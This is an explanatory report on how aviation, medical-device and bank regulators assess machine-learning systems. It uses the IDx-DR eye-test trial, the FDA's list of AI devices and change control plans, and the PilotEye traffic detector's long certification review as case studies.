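# Which Safety and Financial Regulators Can Assess Machine-Learning Systems, and What They Lack

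## What a regulator has to establish about a learning system

Safety and financial regulators are the public authorities that decide whether aircraft, medical devices, nuclear reactors, ships and banks meet legal standards. They developed their methods for machines that engineers design part by part and software that programmers write line by line. Companies now also bring them learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Regulators must still decide whether a system does its job safely enough in the conditions where people will use it, but some of the documents and checks they used to answer that question are no longer relevant.

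A camera system that detects aircraft is a convenient example. Pilots of small planes watch for other traffic by eye, and some of it doesn't broadcast its position. Daedalean, which develops machine learning for avionics, built a system that detects this traffic with cameras and a neural network. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes how the company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used the system as a case study in joint work on how to develop and check such software. PilotEye is a similar commercial detector.

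### Written and learned software

If programmers wrote the detector by hand, they would start from a requirement, such as that the system must alert the pilot to any aircraft within a stated distance, and break it down until each piece was precise enough to code. Under DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, they would then have to show that every requirement leads to code that implements it and that every piece of code leads back to a requirement. This traceability lets a reviewer find out what any line of code is for.

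Developers do not write the learned version that way. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the usual steps. Developers collect labelled examples, in this case pictures with the aircraft marked. A learning algorithm uses these training data to set the network's weights, the numbers that govern how strongly signals pass from one layer to the next. The developers tune the network on further examples and then measure its performance on test data. The finished network is a very long formula, no part of which corresponds to "aircraft within a stated distance".

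The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the links between requirements and implementation as "broken". A large network may use thousands of weights in basic arithmetic, and the designer cannot trace them to any higher-level requirement. An inspector can still check that the program multiplies the right numbers, but this does not establish that the weights are suitable for detecting aircraft.

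Test coverage is also less informative for a learned system. In written software, coverage is the share of the code that tests have exercised, and an unexercised branch may contain an undetected fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single picture of an aircraft can yield 100% coverage. Engineers also list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences, but the FAA warns that with a learned model they may be unable to identify the abnormal behaviour in the first place.

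With its weights fixed, the camera's network gives the same output each time it receives the same frame. The FAA describes such models as fixed and deterministic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, call the outputs "neither random nor unpredictable". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neural networks break the assumption that the same input gives the same output. For a network with fixed weights, that is wrong, or at least conflicts with the FAA's description. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes the problem better when it quotes one of the EASA–Daedalean reports: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Nobody can work out from the design what the network will output for a frame it has never received.

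The evidence therefore has to come mostly from the data and from tests. EASA calls this learning assurance, meaning evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model reaches its required performance and keeps it on new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that too much attention to the development process will leave too little for the finished model. It wants applicants to state and demonstrate measurable properties of the model they install, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Both approaches rely on samples, which must be very large to support any claim about rare failures.

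### Frozen and still-learning models

A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. The FAA calls this "learned AI", as distinct from "learning AI", which continues to adapt in service. It avoided the engineers' terms, offline and online learning, because it worried that readers would think of the internet. If the aircraft detector is frozen, the model used in flight is the one the regulator examined. The developer may still record pictures in flight, retrain the model on the ground and install the new version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the model can be updated.

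If a detector adjusted its own weights after each flight, the regulator would have no fixed model to examine, and two aircraft built with the same equipment would soon carry different models. The FAA treats this as a research topic. It thinks assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, perhaps under new regulations that require active monitoring or repeated certification. Both authorities are starting with frozen models, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

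### Operational domain and distribution shift

A claim that the detector works applies only to particular conditions. The operational domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and its developer has tested it, such as daylight with a minimum visibility over certain kinds of terrain. The model receives only pixels, so someone has to translate these conditions into image properties. "Clear daylight", for example, might become a range of brightness and contrast. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats this translation as a separate step, which derives the model's design domain from the operational domain of the whole system. A regulator needs to check both descriptions.

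Even a crudely defined domain contains many conditions. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) tested AirTrack, a vision system that detects aircraft, and sorted the conditions into three times of day, four degrees of cloud, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather, which makes 1,440 combinations. Each combination still includes endlessly many different images, because the scheme leaves out the other aircraft's type, distance and angle.

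Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, measured its effect on cameras that detect drones, which are similar to the aircraft detector. They trained standard detection networks without any bad-weather images, then compared their results on matching computer-rendered scenes with and without bad weather. The share of drones that the networks missed rose by 15.8 percentage points in snow and 12.7 in fog, while the share of alarms that were false hardly changed. False alarms therefore give an operator little warning that the detector is failing, and when it raises no alarm in snow, the operator cannot tell whether it has missed a drone or the sky is empty.

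The snow was synthetic, and Lenhard and colleagues name the shortage of real bad-weather footage as a key limitation. Their results on real images are no more reassuring. The networks missed about 10% of the drones in a dataset that had also supplied some of the training images. They missed nearly half in another dataset with more distant targets, and adding bad-weather images to the training barely changed that figure. An applicant could truthfully report only the 10% figure, leaving the regulator unaware of the higher one.

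A model can start to perform badly after approval even if its weights never change, so testing it beforehand is not enough. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to monitor the deployed model for signs that the incoming data have changed.

### Three forms of oversight

How much of this a regulator sees, and when, depends on the kind of oversight it exercises.

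Medical devices, aircraft and reactors need a regulator's approval before use, and the applicant has to supply the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has several routes for medical devices, including 510(k) clearance for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market, De Novo for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an aircraft that already holds a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again before it can carry AI. The designer has to show that the system performs its intended function and that any failures stay within acceptable limits.

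Bank regulators supervise the firm on a continuing basis. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, leaves each bank responsible for validating and monitoring its own models, while examiners assess how well the bank manages the risk. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need may use the model first and validate it later, under closer monitoring. The maker of a certified aircraft part does not have that option. Supervising firms and approving products do overlap somewhat, since European supervisors approve the models that large banks use to calculate their capital.

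Ships mostly come under a third arrangement, in which private bodies certify them. These bodies, called classification societies, set technical rules for ships and survey them, often on behalf of the state whose flag the ship flies. The state keeps the legal responsibility, but the society has much of the engineering knowledge. Any judgement about whether regulators can assess an autonomous ship therefore has to consider both the state and the society.

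### Five tests of competence

EASA (2026), in a paper for the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggested questions that an authority might raise early on. One group concerns the authority itself: what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence does it need, and what can it review directly? Five tests follow from taking those questions seriously, and they fit all three forms of oversight:

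1. Has the regulator taken a real submission to a decision?
2. Does it have staff who can question the model?
3. Can it obtain the model and the data?
4. Can it test the model independently?
5. Can it follow changes after approval?

A submission here means a request for approval or, for a bank, the model file that the firm must show its supervisor. A refusal counts as a decision. A decision matters because it forces the regulator to settle how much evidence is enough, which a paper need not do. Agogino and colleagues, for example, list the relevant kinds of evidence at length but expressly leave open how much would suffice. The FAA has taken a partial step by agreeing with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network, which suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard that agreement as a pathfinder.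 It probably is, but agreeing on a method is still one step short of approving a product.

The FAA admits that it "cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience" and has hired specialists. The Federal Reserve's standard of "effective challenge" describes what such reviewers need: the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed. The Federal Reserve wrote it for banks' own reviewers, but a regulator's reviewers need the same. A reviewer assessing the aircraft camera might ask whether the test pictures came from the same flights as the training pictures. Frames taken a second apart look nearly identical, so a detector tested that way would score well because it had been trained on almost the same pictures.

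A regulator cannot answer that question without the data. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank buying a model may not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology. In that case, an examiner cannot get them from the bank either, and would need the power to obtain them from the vendor.

A tester can look for a detector's failures by running it, without access to its weights or training data. In the method of Martin and colleagues, a language model chooses a set of conditions, has matching test images made, runs the detector on them and uses the failures to decide which conditions to test next. This search found failures faster than random sampling. An AI image generator helped make the images, so some failures may come from odd images rather than a weakness that would appear in a real sky. A regulator that can only read the applicant's test report cannot run this check.

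A regulator has to follow both new versions of the model and the old version in new conditions. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) deals with new versions. The maker submits a plan of intended modifications with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the maker can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application, though other changes may still require one. New conditions are harder to follow from an office, because the regulator needs reports from the field, and those depend on someone collecting the right data.

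### Why guidance and in-house AI do not count

Regulators have published a good deal about machine learning, but a long document doesn't show that a regulator can assess these systems, because it can issue guidance without having examined a single model. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's reminder that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a US bank supervisor's notice of guidance issued jointly with other agencies, states that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to comply with the guidance. The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction) from its scope.

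Some of the European material is still in draft. EASA (2026) put the third issue of its concept paper on AI out for comment in June, and its detailed specifications responding to the EU's AI Act are still a proposal. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* calls the means of achieving EASA's objectives an open question, because the agency does not specify the tools or processes. Guidance helps applicants by telling them what to submit, but it does not show whether anyone at the agency could find a flaw in the submission.

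A regulator's own use of AI is even weaker evidence that it can assess a learning system. The FAA distinguishes "safety of AI" from "AI for safety", its term for using AI to improve safety work, such as by mining flight data for early signs of risk. Staff who do this learn something about models in general, but they choose the tool themselves, know what they want from it and can stop using it if it works poorly. An applicant's detector is already finished when the regulator receives it, the company wants it approved, and the regulator has to look for the conditions in which it fails.

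## Medicine: an autonomous eye test and the US list of AI devices

The FDA approved its first AI device, PAPNET, which rechecked Pap smears, in 1995, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the agency's records. In April 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which detects an eye disease in people with diabetes and was the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. Staff using it would have little chance of noticing a missed case, so the FDA had to decide beforehand how many misses it could accept.

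Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The company IDx therefore designed its test for ordinary doctors' offices. A staff member photographs each retina twice and sends the four pictures to a server. The software checks that the pictures are good enough, then reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients who do should see an eye specialist, and the others should take the test again later.

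IDx-DR uses separate neural networks to detect particular signs of disease, such as haemorrhages, and another learned algorithm to combine their results into one answer. This gives a reviewer more to examine than a single large network would, because a specialist can check whether the haemorrhage detector finds haemorrhages. The decision to authorise it still depended mainly on a trial of the whole system.

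### The trial

IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its endpoints, statistics and design. Outside firms controlled the parts of the trial that the company might have influenced. One locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx away from the system, the images and the results until the data were final. Another managed the data and audited the sites.

Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye before received four hours of training, then took the pictures that the software analysed. After each test, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patient's eyes with a different camera and scanned the layers of the retina. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographer's pictures without knowing the software's answers, which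 were then checked against their grades.

That made the trial harder than a laboratory test. An almost identical version of the system had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, but the system detected only about 87% in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to how experts graded the cases. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same pictures that the software received, so disease outside the frame did not count as a missed case. A regulator with only the laboratory result would have expected about a quarter as many missed cases as the trial found.

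*IDx-DR*, a page from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, reproduces the agency's decision summary. The results below cover the 819 participants who had results from both the software and the reading centre. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

| | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Observed (95% interval) | Adjusted estimate (95% interval) |
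|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.4% (81.9–92.9) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 89.5% (86.9–93.1) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |

The observed figures are counts. The software detected more than mild retinopathy in 173 of the 198 people who had it and correctly reported 556 of the 621 others as negative. The adjusted estimates come from a statistical model. Partway through the trial, recruiters sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to include enough cases of disease, and the model adjusts the specificity estimate for this.

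The trial's best estimate of sensitivity was above the 85% target, but the interval around it runs down to about 82%, so the trial did not establish 85% as a minimum. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The planners had discussed the 85% target with the FDA and used it to work out how many people to enrol.

Missing results add some uncertainty. Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 40 had no full grading from the reading centre, and the software could not use the pictures of another 33. If all the missing gradings had contradicted the software, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above 75%.

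The 73 people without a usable result also differed from the rest. Nearly half had lenses that were cloudy or could not be graded, compared with about a tenth of the others, and 47% were Black, compared with 28%. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race, and the FDA repeats this in its decision summary. But a simple comparison of 47% with 28% suggests there was one, so a reviewer would have had good reason to ask why a larger share of Black patients had no usable result.

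The errors were less serious than one would expect from the totals. The software found every case of retinopathy graded worse than moderate, and the FDA reasoned that the disease usually advances slowly enough for a later test to catch a missed case. Of the 238 positive results, 65 were false alarms, but these lead only to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

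Human examiners miss many cases too. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, by the same grading scale. The studies involved different patients, so these figures don't prove that IDx-DR is better than a specialist. For someone who would otherwise skip the examination, the alternative to IDx-DR is no test.

### The conditions the FDA imposed

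The FDA granted IDx's De Novo request 89 days after the company filed it. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only pictures from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. This operational domain is narrow, and a clinic can easily check most of it.

The agency also required warnings about the limits of the test's results. IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, for example, and in the trial it failed to flag 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of that disease. If the software rejects a patient's pictures, the clinic may not treat this as a negative result and must retest the patient or refer them to a specialist. The trial supports this rule, since 10 of the 33 people whose pictures the software rejected had more than mild retinopathy.

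Because IDx-DR was the first device of its type, the FDA also wrote rules, known as special controls, that apply to every later device of the same type. The maker has to:

- describe the algorithm in full and analyse how the software could fail;
- supply clinical data with confidence intervals, including how much results vary with the operator and the camera;
- provide a training programme and test whether it works;
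- state how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

IDx's answer to the last requirement was a protocol that identified which changes to the algorithm would need a new 510(k) submission.

Under the five tests of competence, the FDA clearly took a real submission to a decision and influenced the evidence before anyone collected it. It did not produce that evidence. The agency's summary describes studies by IDx and its contractors but mentions no test of the software by FDA staff.

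### The list of AI devices

Few AI devices reach the market with a trial like this one. The FDA keeps a public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, and recorded an update on 4 September 2026 in *CDRH New*, its log of changes to its device pages. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in the updated file, the latest for a decision made on 29 June. Only 42 entries date from before 2016, while 335 date from 2025.

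By IntuitionLabs' count, 1,553 of the entries (96.2%) went through 510(k) clearance. Another 40 took the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did, and 21 went through premarket approval. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. Many of these mark suspicious areas on a scan or move urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist still reads the image.

The total is approximate because FDA staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. The list also covers only products that the FDA regulates. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that other AI applications in health care include financial and administrative tools.

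A device's place on the list also doesn't show how good the evidence for it was. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 listed devices, which found that only 1.6% of the public summaries mentioned data from a randomised trial. That figure probably makes the evidence look weaker than it is. The FDA states that public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, and a diagnostic test does not always need a randomised trial. The IDx-DR trial, for example, was not randomised, since every participant had both the test and the expert grading. A more telling finding of the same review is that fewer than 1% of the devices had any reported effect on patients' health.

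### How equivalence replaces a trial

In a 510(k) submission, the company compares its device with an earlier one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and its technology must be the same or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the company can show this, the FDA accepts that the new device is about as safe and effective as the old one, and the company does not have to prove from scratch that such a device benefits patients.

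In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a phone app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take under a treatment plan that their clinician has entered. Its predicate, the existing device it was compared with for clearance, was an insulin calculator called d-Nav. UpDoc differs mainly in that it lets patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and uses reported symptoms to hold back a dose or tell the patient to seek help.

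The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists what the company supplied, which is fairly typical of a 510(k) file for software. The file included a point-by-point comparison with the predicate, software requirements and design documents, test results, a risk analysis, and material on cybersecurity. The company also ran usability studies, in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. Under the heading for clinical studies, the FDA wrote "Not applicable".

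The reasoning holds up fairly well for the dose calculation. Doctors already use calculators of this kind, and both products apply rules that a clinician has set, so only the new parts need to be checked. The reasoning is weaker for a learned system that reads images, because two networks with the same purpose and similar overall accuracy can miss different patients. The FDA can and does ask for performance data in such cases, so 510(k) clearance does not mean the model went untested.

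The amount of clinical evidence a company needs depends partly on which existing category its product fits. Makers of eye tests must meet the special controls that the FDA wrote for IDx-DR, even when they use the 510(k) route. The FDA's *TPLC*, a database of device types, lists AEYE Health and Eyenuk among the companies that have since obtained clearance. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE Health's system, with more than 1,200 patients. A modified version of IDx-DR did not need a new trial in 2021. Its maker stated that the modifications did not affect clinical performance and referred the FDA to the original results, according to Innolitics.

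UpDoc, by contrast, falls under an old regulation for devices that calculate lung function. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) describes that regulation as sparse, with no detailed list of controls. So an app that advises patients on insulin doses had to meet fewer written requirements for clinical data than the eye test, whose positive results only send people to a specialist.

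### How a change control plan handles retraining

A predetermined change control plan can let a maker retrain its model without a new submission each time, because the FDA has already reviewed the maker's method for changing it.

Suppose that the maker of an eye test wants to retrain its model every year on new pictures from clinics. The plan would work roughly like this:

1. In its original submission, the maker describes the planned change. The camera, the patients and the type of result will stay the same, and only the weights will change.
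2. The maker sets out how it will collect and label the pictures, how it will test each new version, and what score the version must reach. It also assesses the risks, such as better results for most patients hiding worse results for a smaller group.
3. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorises both.
4. A year later the maker retrains the model on its own computers and freezes the new version. Clinics continue to use the old one.
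5. The maker runs the tests it promised, on pictures that it kept out of the training. If the new version falls short, the maker cannot release it under the plan.
6. If the version passes, the maker records the results, tells users what has changed and installs it, without a new 510(k) submission.

Extending the test to detect glaucoma would fall outside this plan because it would change the device's intended use. The FDA (2025) told UpDoc in its clearance letter that the company must make a new submission if it departs from its plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Otherwise, the product would be "adulterated" and "misbranded", which are legal violations.

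The fifth step is the weak point, because the FDA does not examine each new version before it reaches patients. A maker could train ten versions, test them all on the same pictures and release the one with the highest score. Some of that score would be luck, and luck would account for more of it if the maker reused the pictures every year. A reviewer therefore needs to check that the plan requires fresh test data and limits how many times the maker can test.

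UpDoc's plan is more cautious than the eye-test example. In its summary, the FDA refers to six categories of change but lists only five, including new insulin products, additional languages and readings from new glucose monitors. None of the listed changes involves retraining a model. The company must leave the core dosing logic unchanged, every automated test must pass, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. Programmers can meet such exact standards with written code, but a retrained image model will usually get some new cases wrong, so its pass mark has to be statistical.

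Most makers do not yet use these plans. IntuitionLabs cites a count in which 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had one. The FDA is nevertheless building the plans into its device categories. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*, a June 2026 order classified a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from scans and comes with a change control plan. Later products of that type can use the 510(k) route.

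### The petition to exempt radiology software

According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a consultancy acting for Harrison.ai, which makes AI software for radiology, petitioned the FDA in October 2025. It asked that companies that already had clearance for such software be allowed to add new capabilities without another 510(k) submission. The companies would instead study the software's performance after release. The petition covered programs that help radiologists detect or diagnose disease, analyse images or put urgent cases first.

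Harrison.ai argued that the United States has too few radiologists and that regulation keeps useful tools from those it has. It also argued that a company with a clearance has already shown it can develop this kind of software, and that licensed radiologists would readily notice if a change made a product worse, because they look at the same images.

Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the idea. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include over 200 health systems, told the FDA that the current system "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms that could harm patients", as quoted in Radiology Business's *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

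The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, and Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* sets out its reasons. The agency replied that clearance of one device does not establish that the company can develop the next one. A program that detects suspicious areas needs different tests from one that scores how suspicious an area is, and each new disease needs suitable data and its own standard for the right answer. The petition would also have let companies decide which monitoring was proportionate to the risk, without giving the FDA a way to assess their plans.

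The agency also rejected the argument about radiologists. When software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, the radiologist often cannot tell whether the mark is correct until after a biopsy, so an individual doctor would find it hard to spot a rise in false alarms.

The FDA's best evidence came from examining every 510(k) submission it had cleared over several years for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. Reviewers had put each submission on hold, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies had these problems even though they already had a clearance for similar software.

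A hold shows a flaw in the evidence, and some of those devices may have worked well. The FDA was also defending its own procedure. Even so, the record is a good sign that the agency has staff who can question the model, which is the second test of competence. Before the products reached patients, reviewers found faults in how experienced companies had tested their software. The agency suggested that companies wanting faster updates use change control plans.

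### Generative and continuously learning devices

Until recently, no authorised device appeared to use generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. A study of 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024, cited by IntuitionLabs, found no sign of a large language model.

UpDoc has probably changed that. The company advertises "patient-facing large language models", and the law firm Steptoe identifies the December 2025 clearance as the one UpDoc is referring to. Innolitics was less certain in June 2026, because the company's announcement could have concerned a newer version. The FDA's decision summary does not mention a language model and lists the relevant part only as a "Conversation Service". The agency's list of AI devices also did little to settle the question. The FDA had said it would look for ways to tag products containing language models, and it encouraged companies to disclose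 them.

If the December clearance is the right one, the FDA has authorised a device with a generative component, but not a chatbot that chooses treatments. The language model talks with the patient, and fixed rules calculate the dose. The model can still cause harm by passing on the wrong facts. If a patient mentions yesterday's blood sugar and then today's, the model might pass on yesterday's, and the rules would then produce the wrong dose. The FDA's summary does not include an error rate for this step.

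Other generative products have come close to the market but have not been authorised. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports on a model that assesses chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report. The designation gives a product priority in review, but the maker still has to obtain authorisation.

There is no public record of the FDA authorising a device that keeps learning while clinics use it. The FDA defines the IDx-DR type of device as software with "an adaptive algorithm", which can suggest otherwise, but the version of IDx-DR in the trial was locked. Under a change control plan, too, the manufacturer releases one tested version after another. Public summaries omit too much to rule out an exception.

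In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices. It suggests assessing them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, by testing each competence on benchmarks and then confirming it in the clinic. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions on which the agency wanted advice, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

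One of those questions concerns a gap in change control plans. A company that builds its product on another firm's language model may not control when that model changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes one option, repeating the original benchmark tests on the modified device and comparing the scores. This works only if the supplier tells the company about the change or the company tests often enough to notice it.

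Some generative devices may reach patients before the FDA settles these questions. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that a pilot programme lets companies offer such devices first and prove their safety later. The agency would then have to rely on data from patients already using the devices.

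## Aviation: the PilotEye traffic detector

PilotEye is a safety system that uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft. In December 2021, Avidyne, a US avionics manufacturer, applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an already certified aircraft design. EASA is reviewing the application at the same time, and neither authority appears to have made a decision yet.

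Daedalean, the Zurich company from EASA's case study, supplies the neural networks. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne is the applicant and is responsible for most of the hardware, and Daedalean for the algorithms, the software and one programmable chip.

### What PilotEye does

Many traffic-warning systems rely on radio signals from other aircraft, so they cannot show a bird, a parachute or a glider without a transmitter. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from a US pilots' association, explains that PilotEye uses cameras to scan ahead for these hazards and alerts the pilot, who decides whether to turn. It can identify an object that covers only a few pixels. It still works with some dirt or fog on the lens but performs worse as visibility falls, and Daedalean is working on adding infrared cameras.

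Aviation authorities decide how strict to be with a system based on what would happen if it failed. Each system gets a design assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure would not affect safety. PilotEye is at level C. A failure at this level could reduce the safety margin and add to the pilot's workload (Avionics News, 2023).

That classification makes sense only if pilots keep looking out of the window. If they do, they are no worse off when PilotEye misses a glider than they would be without PilotEye. They might be worse off if they have come to rely on the screen, and EASA warns that people can trust these systems too much.

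Daedalean had more ambitious plans for the same technology. It published a roadmap in which a camera-based landing system would first advise the pilot and then, at level B in 2024, land the aircraft itself in an emergency.

### Five years of review

In April 2022 the FAA wrote an issue paper on the traffic detector, and EASA wrote its equivalent, a certification review item. The agencies use these documents when existing rules do not settle how to show that an unusual design is safe. The agency describes the problem in the document, then works out with the applicant a method that it will accept.

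The agencies also audit the software in four stages, which cover, in order, the plans, the development work, the tests, and whether the finished software complies. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, a promotional article from 2025, reports that both agencies sent delegations to Daedalean for several week-long visits and completed two of the audits. AOPA adds that the third was due to start that summer. If these accounts are right, the FAA and EASA had accepted how Daedalean planned and built the detector, but not yet the evidence that it works.

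The companies kept expecting a certificate sooner than that. Daedalean's roadmap gave a date of 2023. *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick) reported a later target of the end of 2024 or early 2025. In an interview published in August 2025, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, was aiming for the end of that year (Scerri 2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*).

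By then Daedalean had agreed to a takeover. Destinus (2026), a European maker of drones and cruise missiles, announced in January that it had completed the purchase for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus said the civil work would continue, but it put Gouverneur in charge of its military programmes.

PilotEye still appears to have no certificate in late 2026, and neither company seems to have announced the result of the third audit. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026), a magazine article from September, includes PilotEye among the AI products coming to small aircraft. The Destinus announcement describes Daedalean's technology as "certified", but only in the standard company description at the end, and no other source supports the claim. A certificate could be in the agencies' long public lists without a press release, but that seems unlikely, because Gouverneur had told Scerri that certification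 would mean "practically writing history".

### Other candidates

AOPA wrote in 2025 that no authority had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. That still seems to be true of systems on board aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in September 2025 that several manufacturers had applied to EASA and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of the year. EASA's summary of its AI work a year later mentions no such approvals.

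Merlin, a company in Boston, may now be closer to a certificate than PilotEye. Its system is meant to fly an aircraft from take-off to landing and talk to air traffic control. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the flight control computer and the communication system passed the third audit in August. New Zealand's civil aviation authority carried out the audit in coordination with the FAA. AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* reports that the authority also closed an issue paper on the machine-learned speech software, which means that it and Merlin have agreed what evidence the company must provide. Merlin has not said when it expects its first certificate, and neither article says how often the software may misunderstand a controller.

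The Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes is a much easier case. It is at level D, one step below PilotEye, and the pilot can ignore its suggestions. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data, its test results and the conditions in which it would work. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), an account of an industry panel, reports that Collins and the FAA still needed more than a year to agree on a method.

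The Collins network also replaced a conventional algorithm that needed too much computing power. Collins could presumably run that algorithm on the ground and compare its answers with the network's as often as it liked. No existing algorithm gives the right answer for every picture of the sky, so Daedalean has to collect pictures and have people label them. The FAA's agreement with Collins therefore leaves the hardest part of the PilotEye case open.

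### How learning assurance works

EASA and Daedalean worked out most of the method for such cases in two joint studies. The first, in 2019 and 2020, used a camera system that guides aircraft to a runway. The second, reported in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), used the traffic detector.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. For the traffic detector, the steps would be as follows.

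The developer first has to define the operational domain, which covers the objects the detector must find, at what distances, and in what light and weather. These become requirements for the data as well as the software.

Next, the developer has to show that the data cover the domain. The dataset must contain enough examples of every relevant condition. If only a few hundred of a million pictures were taken at dusk, there would be little reason to trust the detector at that time of day. Daedalean collects pictures by flying its own aircraft and helicopter over Europe and the United States, from deserts to mountains. It also keeps a record of each item of data from its source to its label, so that an auditor can trace it. Later, someone outside the data-preparation team checks that the data meet the requirements and that the developers used them correctly.

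Before training, the developer chooses the measures of success and the kinds of network to try. It then trains several networks, compares them on validation data and selects one before using the test data. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same test data can invalidate the guarantee, for the same reason that repeated testing weakens a medical change control plan.

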